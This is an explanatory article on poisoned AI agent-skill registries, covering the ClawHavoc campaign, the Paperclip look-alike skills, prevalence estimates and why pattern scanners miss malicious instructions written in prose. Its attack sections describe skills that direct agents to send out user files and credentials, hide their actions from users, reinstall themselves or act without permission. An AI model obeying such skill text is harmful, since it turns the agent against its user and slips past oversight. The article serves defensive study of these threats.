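# Poisoned skill registries and why pattern scanners miss instructions written in prose

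## Agent skills, registries and scanners

An agent skill is a folder of instructions, with optional scripts and reference files, that an AI agent loads to carry out a kind of task. The agent is a language model that can run commands and open files, and it follows the skill's instructions. One plain sentence in a skill can therefore cause harm, even if the folder contains no malicious code. Most early scanners looked for suspicious strings rather than harmful instructions written in prose.

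Pattern scanners check skills against signatures or pattern rules. A signature is a fixed identifier of known malware, such as a file hash. A pattern rule, often a regular expression (regex), matches text or code with a given surface form, such as a command that downloads a file and immediately runs it. Neither method interprets what the text means, so a prose instruction, written in ordinary language with no code to carry it out, may match nothing. Defenders have since turned to model-assisted review, in which a language model reads the skill and assesses what it would make an agent do. They also use sandbox runs, in which an agent tries the skill on an isolated machine while software records its actions, and provenance checks, which examine who published a skill, where it came from and whether it has changed since someone reviewed it.

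### What a skill contains and how an agent loads it

Anthropic introduced skills in autumn 2025 and made the format an open standard that December. The command-line coding agents Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex CLI (OpenAI) and Gemini CLI (Google) had all adopted skills by the time *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed two public catalogues of them.

The format asks for very little. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires one file, SKILL.md, which opens with a short block of labelled fields. Two of these are compulsory: a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024, which should cover both what the skill does and when to use it. The instructions follow, and here the specification imposes no format at all. An author may add folders for scripts, reference documents and assets such as templates. A complete, harmless SKILL.md can be this short:

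```
---
name: csv-summary
description: Summarises CSV files. Use when the user wants an overview of a table.
---
1. Open the CSV file that the user names.
2. Run scripts/summary.py on it and report the row count and column averages.
3. If a column holds dates, read references/dates.md before reporting.
```

When a session starts, the agent loads only the name and description of each installed skill into its system prompt, the standing text that comes before the user's first message. This takes roughly 100 tokens (word fragments) per skill. If the user then asks for an overview of a sales table, the model matches the request to the description and opens SKILL.md, which adds the three numbered steps to its context, the text it works from. The specification's recommended length for this part is under 5,000 tokens. The agent then opens the table and runs the script. It reads the note on dates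 only if it finds a column of dates.

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* illustrates the same sequence with a skill for PDF files. Claude reads the main file, finds that the task involves a form, reads a second file about forms, and proceeds. The skill also bundles a Python script that extracts form fields, which Claude can run without loading it into context. This saves tokens, but the model may execute code it has never read. An agent may also open any bundled file later, so a reviewer who reads only SKILL.md misses some of what the agent might act on.

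Each stage is open to a different kind of attack. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a test collection of malicious skills, links the opening fields to abuse of identity and permissions, the instructions to prompt injection (text that steers a model towards an attacker's ends) and the scripts to conventional malicious code. An attacker needs no technical expertise to write malicious instructions. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a CSV summariser, much like the one above, whose last step tells the agent to send the user's file to an outside address and presents this as validation. The skill needs no script because the agent can already send the file.

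### From author to registry to agent

A skill registry is a public catalogue where users and agents find and install skills. As far as is publicly known, attackers have hit ClawHub harder than any other registry. It serves OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine and became hugely popular in early 2026. OpenClaw's *ClawHub* (2026), the registry's documentation as of 2 February, describes how skills are published and installed. An author uploads a bundle of files, and ClawHub stores it, parses its metadata, assigns a version number and indexes the skill for search. Users can then find, download and install the skill. Every later upload creates a new version.

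At that time, anyone with an account at least one week old on the code-hosting site GitHub could upload skills to ClawHub. Snyk (2026), a software-security company, noted the same week that ClawHub required no code signing or security review, and that skills ran without a sandbox by default. Moderation took place after publication and relied on user reports. Any signed-in user could report a skill, and ClawHub automatically hid it after more than three separate reports. ClawHub's May documentation still included the one-week rule, but by then ClawHub also ran automated scans. According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, ClawHub now withholds each release from search and installation until it passes security checks.

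The registries SkillsMP and skills.rest gather skills from public code repositories, so authors don't need to submit them. Liu and colleagues found no mandatory security review at either registry in December 2025. In November 2026, Yang and colleagues still listed no scanner for either. Another catalogue, skills.sh, displays audits by three security companies.

Once installed, a skill acts with the agent's permissions. According to Snyk, a skill in OpenClaw can use the command line, read and write files, access credentials stored in environment variables and configuration files, and send messages by email, Slack or WhatsApp. It also has access to a memory that persists between sessions. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, packages from npm, the JavaScript registry, can execute code just as freely as skills, so Snyk overstates the contrast when it describes traditional software packages as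 running in isolation. Liu and colleagues identify autonomy as the difference. The agent loads a skill when a task seems to call for it, often without anyone reading the text first.

Liu and colleagues also describe a "consent gap" between what users approve and what skills do. A user accepts the whole skill once, and it can then read and write files, fetch code and open network connections without further prompts. Researchers at Cato CTRL demonstrated the gap in December 2025 with a supposed GIF maker that silently downloaded and ran ransomware.

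Xiong and Zhang (2026) point out in *After the Party*, a study of ClawHub's growth, that the same skill text carries different capabilities under different host settings; an instruction to run a shell command has no effect if the host forbids shell access. They searched 64,324 readable skills for signs of privileged capabilities such as file, shell, network or credential access, and found at least one sign in 85% of them. The measure is loose because their rules match wording and even a web address can count, and a match does not show that the skill ever uses the capability. Only 450 of the 153,986 matches came from fields in which the author had declared the capability, so a user who wants to know what a skill will need has to read it.

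Few people could read every skill in these registries. The table gives the sizes of three of them, with the date of each count. One count comes from *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026), which tested a scanner on all of ClawHub.

| Registry | Date | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | 20 March 2026 | 33,399 skills | Xiong and Zhang |
| ClawHub | 20 April 2026 | 66,157 skills | *From Instructions to Exploits* |
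| ClawHub | 22 June 2026 | 65,175 skills | Xiong and Zhang |
| ClawHub | 14 July 2026 | 68,096 skills | Xiong and Zhang |
| ClawHub | November 2026 (publication) | 85,130 skills crawled | Yang and colleagues |
| SkillsMP | June 2026 (publication) | over 1.6 million skills | Guo and colleagues |
| SkillsMP | November 2026 (publication) | over 4 million skill files | Yang and colleagues |
| skills.rest | December 2025 | 27,365 skills collected | Liu and colleagues |

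The ClawHub figures come from separate crawls, so small differences between them mean little. Together they suggest the registry doubled within about a month in spring and then barely changed in size until July. SkillsMP's total is not comparable with ClawHub's because SkillsMP indexes files it finds in repositories.

### Malicious, vulnerable and suspicious skills

Published estimates of how many skills are dangerous range from under 1% to more than a third, mostly because they count different things. Yang and colleagues provide usable definitions based on intent and harm. A malicious skill shows intent to compromise its user, for instance by stealing credentials, even if the attempt would do no damage. A vulnerable skill, which Yang and colleagues call "risky", has an honest purpose but could still cause harm, for example because its author left a secret key in the text or told the agent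 to install a library without specifying an exact version. A suspicious skill contains something whose purpose a reviewer cannot determine, such as unexplained obfuscated text.

The headline of Snyk's audit of 3,984 skills conflates malicious payloads with security flaws in general. It gives the number of malicious payloads as 1,467, but in the body that is the number of skills with a security flaw of any severity, including carelessly handled keys and simply fetching outside web content. The audit found at least one critical issue in 534 skills, and human reviewers confirmed malicious payloads in 76, about one-nineteenth of the headline figure.

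Liu and colleagues report a similarly large number, but more carefully. They found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of 31,132 skills, and they state that "vulnerability" covers deliberate malice, negligence and dangerous patterns, which their method cannot reliably tell apart. They also report that 5.2% of skills contain high-severity patterns that strongly suggest malicious intent, but they got this figure from a fixed table that assigns a severity to each pattern, without anyone examining the intent behind each skill.

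Even a scanner built to find malicious skills can flag many more than are later confirmed. In *From Instructions to Exploits*, the scanner picked out 2,473 candidates from the 66,157 skills on ClawHub. Further tests and manual review confirmed 627 as malicious, about a quarter of the candidates and just under 1% of the registry. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026), another study of the whole registry, counts a skill as flagged when a detector reports it and as confirmed when human reviewers uphold the report. It counts a case as exploited end to end only when a harmless test payload runs through it.

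Confirmed counts are also limited because they depend on how much a team checks and when. In the same month that Snyk confirmed its 76, Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, nearly all from the ClawHavoc malware campaign, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026). A confirmed count is best read as a minimum for the date it was made.

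Even "confirmed" malicious labels are sometimes overturned on review. Yang and colleagues re-examined two collections of real skills that earlier researchers had labelled malicious, and upheld 95 of 157 labels in one and 148 of 193 in the other. They judged 34 of the 157 skills to be plainly benign. Any test that relied on the old labels would have counted a scanner as wrong for correctly passing those 34.

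### How to measure a scanner

Tests of scanners often use three measures. Recall is the share of malicious skills that a scanner flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign skills it flags. Precision is the share of flagged skills that are malicious.

Suppose a registry holds 1,000 skills, 10 of them malicious, and a scanner flags 8 of the malicious skills and 99 of the 990 benign ones. The scanner's recall is 8/10, or 80%, and its false-positive rate is 99/990, or 10%. But only 8 of its 107 flags are correct, so its precision is about 7.5%. A reviewer would have to check more than 12 false alarms for every malicious skill found.

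Now run the same scanner on a test set of 500 malicious and 500 benign skills. It flags 400 of the first and 50 of the second. Recall and false-positive rate have not moved, yet precision has jumped to 89%. If *p* is the share of malicious skills in the collection, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Researchers' test sets have a far higher share of malicious skills than any registry does. Yang and colleagues tested scanners on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills, so 60% were malicious, whereas *From Instructions to Exploits* confirmed about 1% of the skills on ClawHub as malicious. Precision from such a test therefore does not carry over to a registry, and neither does the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Recall and the false-positive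 rate carry over better, provided the test skills resemble the real ones.

Scanner results also depend on what the test counts as a hit. The scanner that Liu and colleagues built reached 82.5% recall and 86.7% precision on hand-labelled skills, but its target was vulnerability, which they define broadly, so the figures do not measure how well it detects malicious skills. Yang and colleagues left risky and suspicious skills out of their test because the scanners have no separate verdict for them. This makes the results clearer, but they do not cover skills that a registry still has to decide about.

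ClawHub's latest size is about 85,000 skills. If 1% of them were malicious, the scanner in the example would flag more than 8,000 harmless skills and miss about 170 malicious ones.

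## The known ways of poisoning a registry

The table lists seven ways attackers poison a registry to get a harmful skill onto users' machines. Attackers often combine them, and each leaves evidence in a different place. The evidence is often in the skill's text or code, but sometimes both are clean and only the publisher's identity or the skill's history reveals the attack.

| Kind | What the attacker does | Where the evidence lies |
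|---|---|---|
| Fake prerequisite | Tells the user or agent to install a "required" tool that is really malware | Text, and the download it points to |
| Malicious bundled script | Puts harmful code in the skill's folder | Code |
| Redirecting prose instruction | Writes directions that turn the agent against its user | Text |
| Split harm | Divides the harmful act between instructions and a script | Text and code, read together |
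| Impersonation | Publishes under a name close to that of a trusted skill or publisher | Publisher record |
| Manipulated ranking or selection | Words the skill so that search or the agent favours it | Text, and the registry's search and install records |
| Change after approval | Publishes a clean skill and alters it later | History |

### ClawHavoc and the fake prerequisite

ClawHavoc, the campaign that first drew wide attention to poisoned skills, relied on fake prerequisites. *ClawHavoc*, an analysis by the emergency response team of the Chinese security company Antiy, dates the first malicious skill on ClawHub to 27 January 2026. It posed as a trading bot for the prediction market Polymarket. On 31 January, seven accounts published 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from a single account. Koi Security disclosed and named the campaign the next day.

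Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) describes an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. An OpenClaw agent helped with the search, and researcher Oren Yomtov validated every finding. They found 341 malicious skills and attributed 335 of them to the ClawHavoc campaign.

The 335 skills used nearly identical tactics. Someone looking for a YouTube summariser would find a skill with long, professional-looking documentation. Its prerequisites section listed a utility named openclaw-agent. Windows users were told to download a password-protected archive and run the program inside, a trojan that records keystrokes. Snyk's scanner treats password-protected archives as a warning sign. Mac users were told to copy a command from a web page into the terminal. The command fetched a script, which downloaded and ran Atomic Stealer. This program, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month, collects saved passwords,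 browser data, Telegram sessions, the SSH keys used to log in to remote servers, and data from more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

The skill's folder held documentation with a link, and the malware was on servers elsewhere. The attackers did not need a flaw in OpenClaw. Antiy CERT compares the method to ClickFix, a scam in which a fake error message persuades people to paste in a command as a repair. In that account, the victim is a person who follows the instructions on the page. Guo and colleagues point out that the same text also works on an agent, which may mistake the prerequisite for ordinary setup guidance and install the tool itself. Defenders have to allow for both, because a record of the agent's actions will not include a command that the user pasted into a terminal.

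The attackers chose lures that would attract valuable victims or a wide audience. Koi counted 111 supposed cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities and 28 automatic updaters. The attackers made little effort to hide the payload in the text. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub skills target OpenClaw users*, a parallel investigation of the same campaign, found many payloads in plain text in the first paragraph of SKILL.md, the first of them within a few minutes. The investigation found no sign that anyone was scanning ClawHub, so ClawHavoc's early success is little evidence of how good scanners were.

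Sources cite three different totals for the campaign: 341, 824 and 1,184. The totals count different things, and the 1,184 figure is older than the 824 figure, so together they don't show how the campaign grew.

- Koi's 341 covers every malicious skill among the 2,857 it audited around 1 February, including six outside ClawHavoc.
- Antiy CERT's 1,184, dated 5 February, covers malicious packages in ClawHub's historical repository, so it includes those that ClawHub had already removed. Twelve accounts published them, and the two most active were responsible for 1,067.
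- Koi's 824, dated 16 February, covers all the malicious skills it had found by the time the registry passed 10,700 skills. Koi reported that ClawHavoc had expanded, but did not attribute all 824 to it.

Antiy CERT also defines the campaign more broadly, including skills with harmful code in their own scripts, which Koi treats separately. The 1,184 is the best available count of malicious packages that attackers had uploaded by early February, but dividing it by the number of skills then on the site would not give a valid rate.

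ClawHub's maintainers had removed many of the skills by 3 February. When Antiy CERT published its count, 60 packages from one account were still available, with 14,285 downloads between them. Trend Micro investigated a set of skills that largely overlapped with Koi's 341 and found copies on SkillsMP, on skills.sh and in OpenClaw's GitHub repository after ClawHub had removed the originals.

### Harm in the code, the text or both

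Koi classified six malicious skills separately from ClawHavoc. Three used a different fake prerequisite, a supposed authentication tool, and their Mac version fetched its payload from the same server as ClawHavoc. The other three contained the malicious code in their own scripts.

Two of these were Polymarket tools with what looked like working search functions. Around line 180 of the script, the attacker had inserted a command that ran whenever someone searched for a market. It opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an outsider run commands on the user's machine. The third, a weather tool named rankaj, read the file where OpenClaw stores its keys and sent the contents to an outside address. In all three, the evidence is in the code, where a conventional malware analyst would look for it.

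Guo and colleagues found routines for stealing data and credentials in malicious skills that closely match those in known malicious Python packages. A malicious package usually acts when someone installs or imports it, but a skill's script runs while the agent is working on a task, so reading a credentials file can look like part of logging in. A script's effects can also continue after the skill is used. The setup script of a skill named project-init changed Claude Code's settings so that every later session fetched and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again.

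A prose instruction can redirect an agent without any script. Guo and colleagues describe a skill for building mobile apps that opens with a policy on how the agent must respond. The policy restricts the agent to one fixed reply, forbids it to explain what it is doing and makes it take all its actions through the command line. The rest of the skill is an ordinary workflow. The policy steals nothing by itself, but it removes the running commentary that might help a user notice something is wrong.

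Zenity (2026), a company that sells security for agents, reported two skills whose instructions protected the skills themselves. One told the agent to amend its own system prompt so that it would reinstall the skill if anyone deleted it. The other had the agent uninstall Claude's own tool for creating skills and put the skill in its place, without notifying the user. Zenity announced these findings when it launched a scanning product. It did not name the skills, so outsiders cannot easily check the findings.

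An attacker can split a harmful act between a skill's text and a bundled script, which makes each part harder to judge on its own. In Guo and colleagues' definition, the agent follows the text to prepare something, such as a file, which the script then uses to complete the act. Legitimate skills often have an agent write a configuration file or a script read one, so a reviewer has to follow the file from the instruction to the script to see what the two do together. Guo and colleagues generated 618 skills of this kind for their test collection, and 568 (92%) showed the intended behaviour when a coding agent ran them in an isolated container.

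Real cases of that exact form are harder to find. The closest that Guo and colleagues describe are two skills, moltbookagent and publish-dist. Their SKILL.md files describe the agent as an autonomous being with its own ambitions, which could pass for eccentric role-play if that were all they did. But a helper script then rewrites the agent's prompt to give it a new purpose and direct it to collect other agents' prompts and spread the project to them. Snyk listed both among eight confirmed malicious skills still live on ClawHub on 5 February.

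### Which attacks turn up most often

Guo and colleagues also provide the most detailed breakdown of malicious skills found in the wild. Two security researchers reviewed the text and code of each candidate and agreed on its labels, which left 703 malicious skills from 50 ClawHub accounts. Of these, 607 (86.3%) used a fake prerequisite. Two accounts published 569 of the 703 (81%), and 247 targeted cryptocurrency users.

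Only 12 skills, or 1.7%, attacked the agent's goals, identity or the priority of its instructions. Five redirected its goals, three overrode earlier instructions, two replaced its identity, one told it to ignore safety rules, and one inserted biased or false content into its output.

Some of this concentration comes from how the team built the collection. They started from public disclosures and then looked for other skills by the same accounts. This finds more of the campaigns already reported but can easily miss a lone attacker nobody has noticed. A skill that quietly shifts an agent's goals is also less likely to be reported than one that installs a password stealer. The 12 cases are therefore weak evidence that such attacks are rare. The sample is also a poor basis for ranking scanners, since a tool that recognises one campaign's downloads can do well on it.

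Guo and colleagues call prompt injection nearly absent from their wild sample, while Snyk found it in 91% of the malicious skills it had confirmed. The two samples share some skills, and most of the gap probably comes from how each defines prompt injection. Snyk includes any hidden or deceptive instruction outside the skill's stated purpose, and its tool flags a fake prerequisite as prompt injection in a scan Snyk printed as an example. Guo and colleagues mostly classify fake prerequisites as malware delivery, but they present one of their two opening examples, a Google Workspace skill with a fake openclaw-agent prerequisite, as prompt injection.

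Prompt injection appeared in a small minority of the known cases if the term means an attack on the agent's goals or identity, but in the great majority if it also covers deceptive text that gets malware installed. Snyk's wider definition better reflects how the attacks worked, since they relied on prose to persuade. But Snyk also found malicious code patterns in every skill it confirmed as malicious, counting commands written into the instructions. Attacks that used only prose, with no suspicious command or script, were therefore uncommon among those that investigators caught in early 2026.

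### False names and favoured listings

An attacker can also exploit users' trust in a name. Typosquatting, the oldest form, relies on small spelling mistakes. Koi counted 29 skills with names such as clawhubb and cllawhub, which a user might type when looking for ClawHub's own command-line tool. ClawHub removed one imitation of that tool on 3 February, but Snyk soon found a variant named clawdhub1 with nearly 100 installations. Attackers also imitate well-known brands. In an earlier public collection of 157 malicious skills, Guo and colleagues traced 86 to a single upload that impersonated companies such as Spotify, DocuSign and LinkedIn.

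Scope squatting imitates the publisher instead of the skill. On skills.sh, a skill's identifier starts with the organisation, which is the publisher's scope, followed by the repository and the skill's name. An attacker who registers a similar scope can leave the rest of the identifier unchanged. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* documents a case from July 2026. Someone created the GitHub organisation getpaperclipai, which resembles paperclipai, the publisher of the popular AI tool Paperclip, and copied the entire genuine repository, including its skills. The same person also set up a look-alike of another AI tool, Browser Use.

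At first the copied skills were identical to the originals, so a scanner that judged only their contents would have been right to pass them. The warning signs were in the publisher record, where the organisation's name had an extra word and the account had no observed public activity before the day it made the copy.

Once a malicious skill is in the registry, the attacker needs users to find it and agents to pick it. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (Saha, Faghih and Feizi, 2026) tested whether wording alone could influence both steps. Skills with altered wording reached the top ten search results in 80% of cases. Agents chose the altered skill over a functionally equivalent original in 77.6% of paired trials, averaged over four models.

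Each altered skill competed with 20 others from its category, so a random ordering would have put it in the top ten about half the time. An agent with no preference between two equivalent skills would also choose the altered one half the time. The effect is substantial but falls well short of full control over what users see and agents choose. The search test also used a model of registry search rather than live traffic. Evidence of this kind of manipulation is hard to collect because the favoured description need not mention anything harmful. A registry may have to look for skills that rank much higher than their use would explain.

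High install counts can also make a malicious skill more visible. Zenity reported one that passed 250,000 installs over several months and entered the top 150 of a popular registry. The Paperclip copies also appeared among the trending skills on skills.sh. They steered agents' choices directly, with instructions that described the attacker's repository as the only supported source for Paperclip and warned agents away from the genuine package.

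### Clean when listed, malicious later

The Paperclip copies are also the best-documented case of a skill changing after approval. A listing on skills.sh can keep its name and install count while the owner changes its files. Users who judge a skill by its popularity may then be trusting a reputation based on an earlier, harmless version.

Zenity Labs reconstructed the sequence from the repository's history and archived pages. The family first appeared on skills.sh on 5 July, when one of its skills already showed 2,264 installs and the skill files were still clean. On 6 July the attacker added malicious code to the Paperclip program in the same repository but did not change the skills. The skills turned malicious on 11 July, when the attacker put the same installation guide in seven places, with instructions for agents to download and run a program from the attacker's server. That day the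 family ranked eighth on the registry's 24-hour trending list.

The fetched program searched more than 100 locations for SSH keys, cloud credentials, database logins and access tokens, and sent what it found to the attacker. The main skill files still described legitimate tasks. An agent opened the installation guide only if it needed to install or start Paperclip. Several skills in the family didn't contain the guide themselves but referred agents to another skill that did. Someone who reviewed only one of those skills would not have seen the harmful command.

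Zenity Labs noticed the family on 1 August while running a large batch of skills in isolation. Vercel, the company that runs skills.sh, and GitHub removed the listings and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity Labs' report. By then the displayed counters added up to more than 1.7 million installs. That total covers several related skills and includes repeat installs by the same users and installs from days when the files were clean, so it is not a count of victims. Zenity Labs says it does not know how many people the malware affected. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* notes Zenity Labs' commercial interest in the story, though the repository's dated changes and the archived trending pages support its timeline.

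The same attacker tried the Python package registry PyPI twice that month, with variants of the same credential stealer. Researchers identified the first package in under two hours and the second in under one. The malicious skills stayed up on skills.sh for 22 days. The comparison is imperfect because the packages contained the stealer, while the skills contained only instructions for fetching it, but PyPI's long-established monitoring still worked far faster than any monitoring of skills.sh.

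An attacker can get a similar effect without editing the skill. Snyk found that 2.9% of skills on ClawHub, and 21% of those it had confirmed as malicious, fetched content from an outside address at run time and acted on it. Whoever controls that address can change what the skill does after it has passed review, and the skill's own history will show no change. Pinning the skill to a reviewed version would have protected earlier users from the altered Paperclip guide, but it doesn't block instructions fetched from an outside server.

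### Why the prevalence figures disagree

Published figures for the share of dangerous skills differ by a factor of nearly 80. The table shows what some of the best-known figures count.

| Source | Date | What counts | Skills examined | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | December 2025 | At least one potential vulnerability | 31,132 | 26.1% |
| Koi | 1 February 2026 | Malicious | 2,857 | 11.9% |
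| Snyk | 5 February 2026 | At least one critical issue | 3,984 | 13.4% |
| Snyk | 5 February 2026 | Malicious payload confirmed by a person | 3,984 | 1.9% |
| Koi | 16 February 2026 | Malicious | over 10,700 | about 7.7% |
| ESET | First half of 2026 | Directly malicious | about 900,000 | about 0.3% |

The ESET row comes from Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026), which summarizes the security company's threat report. ESET also flagged about 25,000 other skills, nearly 3%, as suspicious.

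Most of the gap comes from different definitions. Liu and colleagues' 26.1% figure covers vulnerabilities of every kind and includes no skills from ClawHavoc, because they collected their sample before the campaign began.

Snyk's audit ranks problems by severity. The critical category covers prompt injection, malicious code and suspicious downloads. High-severity problems include keys left in the text, and medium-severity ones include fetching outside content, which Snyk found in 17.7% of ClawHub's skills, though many skills exist to fetch web pages. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), a technical report that uses matching categories, also flags any skill with direct access to money, while noting that such access is not inherently malicious. These labels help a user decide what to check, but they do not measure how many authors are attackers.

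Snyk's reviewers examined only a few hundred skills by hand, so even the number of skills with critical issues does not establish how many are malicious. If all 76 confirmed payloads were among the 534 skills with critical issues, the other 458 might include false alarms, careless mistakes and unconfirmed attacks. The true share of malicious skills in Snyk's collection is probably between 1.9% and 13.4%, and the audit does not provide enough evidence to narrow that range much.

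Timing matters almost as much, because the registries grew so quickly. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) reports that ClawHub had fewer than 2,000 skills in January and nearly 50,000 in April. A campaign of several hundred skills would make up a large share of the January registry but a very small share of the April one. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, cites a Bitdefender estimate that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills analysed in the platform's first weeks were malicious, but the registry was then very small and under attack.

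Paubox's *Researchers find thousands of malicious AI skills as technique spreads* reports that the number of malicious skills in one dataset, apparently ESET's, rose from about 600 to more than 3,000 between March and May 2026. The dataset grew from 60,000 skills to nearly 900,000 over the same period, so the malicious share fell from about 1% to about 0.3%. Part of the rise in the count must reflect the wider search.

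When an audit finds a high rate of malicious skills, one campaign can account for most of them. Without the 335 ClawHavoc skills, Koi's audit would have found six malicious skills among 2,522, or about 0.2%.

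## Why pattern rules fail on instructions written in prose

Pattern scanners may use file hashes, regular expressions, YARA rules or rules over parsed code. Each kind works differently, and the harmless csv-summary skill shown earlier can illustrate all four. Suppose its script, summary.py, contains the following:

```python
import csv, re, sys

number = re.compile(r"-?\d+(\.\d+)?")
with open(sys.argv[1], newline="") as table:
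    rows = list(csv.DictReader(table))
print("Rows:", len(rows))
for column in rows[0]:
    values = [float(row[column]) for row in rows if number.fullmatch(row[column])]
    if values:
        print(column, sum(values) / len(values))
```

The script opens the table that the user named, counts its rows and prints the average of each column that holds numbers.

### How four kinds of rule reach a verdict

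A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file into a short string that is, for practical purposes, unique to that file's exact bytes. The scanner computes the hashes of SKILL.md and summary.py and looks them up in a list of hashes of known malicious files. Neither is there, so it reports nothing. It would also report nothing about new malware, or about a known malicious file with one character changed, because any change to a file produces an unrelated hash. However, hash matching almost never flags the wrong file.

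A regular expression describes a set of strings. The expression `compile\s*\(` matches the word "compile", followed by any amount of space and an opening bracket. The scanner tries it at every position in the text and records each match. Malware sometimes uses Python's built-in compile function, which prepares text to run as code, so the rule has a reasonable purpose. It fires on line 3 of summary.py, but the call there is re.compile, which only prepares a search pattern for numbers. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same mistake among the false alarms of Cisco's Skill Scanner.

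YARA, a tool that malware analysts use to classify files, adds logic to string matching. A YARA rule lists strings, byte sequences or regular expressions and sets a condition on them. A rule for credential theft might require a file to contain both the name of a folder that holds SSH keys and a command that sends data. The script summary.py does not match this rule because it contains neither. Requiring both strings prevents many false alarms, but the rule also matches a script that mentions them on separate lines and never sends the keys.

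A rule over parsed code checks the script's structure. A parser first turns the script into a syntax tree, in which every call and assignment is a node. An analyser then traces how values pass between nodes and records the links in a dependence graph. In summary.py, the data flow from the user's file through the rows and values to the screen. The scanner in *From Instructions to Exploits* gives each value a sensitivity level and each function a set of capabilities. One of its rules fires when a sensitive value reaches a function that sends data over the network. This script has no such function, so the rule does not fire. The tree also shows that compile belongs to the re module here, which is enough to avoid the false alarm on line 3.

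Scanners usually give each rule a severity and block a skill if one match is severe enough or if the combined severity scores reach a set total.

SKILL.md could also include the sentence from Yang and colleagues' CSV example that tells the agent to send the user's table to an outside address.

| Kind of rule | What it compares | Result for the harmless skill | Result after the malicious sentence |
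|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | The exact bytes of a file | No match | No match, because the altered file is new |
| Regular expression | Strings | False alarm on line 3 | The same false alarm, plus a match if some rule covers the sentence's wording |
| YARA rule | Combinations of strings | Condition false | Condition false, unless its strings cover the wording |
| Rule over parsed code | The flow of values in code | No finding | No finding, because the script has not changed |

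Unless a rule happens to cover the new sentence, the scanner still flags only the harmless line. *From Instructions to Exploits* avoids this by having a language model translate the instructions into a small set of function calls, such as reading a file or sending data, before it applies any rules. The rules then depend on the model's interpretation of the text, so the scanner as a whole is no longer a pattern scanner.

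### The argument in three premises

The case against pattern rules for prose rests on three premises.

1. A pattern rule fires on a limited set of surface forms.
2. One request can take indefinitely many wordings, and the agent itself turns the wording into commands.
3. The words of a malicious request also occur in honest skills, because malice lies in the relation between the task a skill advertises and the action it requests.

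If all three hold, widening a rule to catch more malicious skills also makes it flag more legitimate ones.

This conclusion applies to skills the rule's author has not seen. Anyone can write rules that sort a fixed collection perfectly, for example by listing the hash of every malicious file in it.

### A finite list against open-ended wording

Pattern rules match only the forms they describe, so even very large collections have limits. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) combines pattern rules with test runs and review by agents. Its designers started with 115,209 regular expressions and YARA rules and kept 58,674 after removing duplicates and unusable entries, but they still treat a match only as a reason for further analysis. The code analysis in *From Instructions to Exploits* covers 191 Python functions, 91 JavaScript functions and 59 shell commands.

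Gaps in rules for code are often easy to close. Yang and colleagues describe a weather skill that also added an outsider's SSH key to those the user's machine accepts. One scanner had a rule for this and caught it, while another had no such rule. The missing rule would be simple to write because code usually adds a key in one of only a few ways.

Instructions written in prose don't follow a short list of forms that a rule could match. *From Instructions to Exploits* acknowledges that nobody can enumerate the instructions that might appear in real skills, so its scanner translates them first. Liu, Chen and colleagues used regular expressions for scripts but added a language model for SKILL.md, because malicious directions vary so much in style and phrasing. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) gives an example from a related area, the short descriptions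 that tell an agent what an outside tool does. A Cisco YARA rule for detecting coercive wording in these descriptions recognised fixed phrases but missed paraphrases of the same demand.

*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) points out that in an attack written in prose, the operating system never executes the payload. The agent reads the instruction, decides how to carry it out and composes the command itself, so the command does not exist yet when the scanner examines the folder.

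Yang and colleagues' review of missed skills shows how much of the problem comes from prose. They categorized 1,935 misses from four scanners that used only rules, counting a skill once for each scanner that missed it.

- In 1,120 cases (58%), no rule covered the harmful behaviour or the form it took.
- In 482 cases (25%), the harm lay in natural-language instructions, with no command for a rule to match. Their example is a fake prerequisite of the kind used in ClawHavoc.
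- In 310 cases (16%), a rule fired but its severity or score was too low to block the skill.

Most of the rest were labelling errors in the test sets. Prose was therefore a major cause of misses but not the largest, and ClawHub's rule engine produced 628 of the coverage gaps. More and stricter rules could fix many of the other misses if they did not also flag legitimate skills.

### The same words in honest skills

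Two invented skills show why they do. One deploys websites and the other suggests recipes, and both contain the same request.

```
---
name: site-deploy
description: Builds the user's website and uploads it to their server.
---
This skill needs shell access to run commands on your machine.
```

```
---
name: recipe-finder
description: Suggests dinners from the ingredients the user has at home.
---
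This skill needs shell access to run commands on your machine.
```

A rule that checks only the last line must treat both skills the same way. Flagging them blocks a legitimate deployment tool that needs a shell, while passing them misses the recipe finder, which has no need to run commands. Snyk's *Why Your “Skill Scanner” Is Just False Security (and Maybe Malware)* (2026) uses the same contrast.

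A more complex rule could also check the description and allow shell access for certain kinds of task. Its author would then need an open-ended list of honest reasons to use a shell, in every possible wording. The publisher also writes the description, so the rule would rely on an unverified claim about the skill's purpose.

Real skills show the same overlap. Yang and colleagues found a benign skill that told the agent to start the next phase of a task without asking the user's permission, and a scanner flagged this as an attempt to bypass permission checks. Liu, Chen and colleagues found a malicious email skill that also told the agent to act without asking permission, in this case to copy every message to an outsider.

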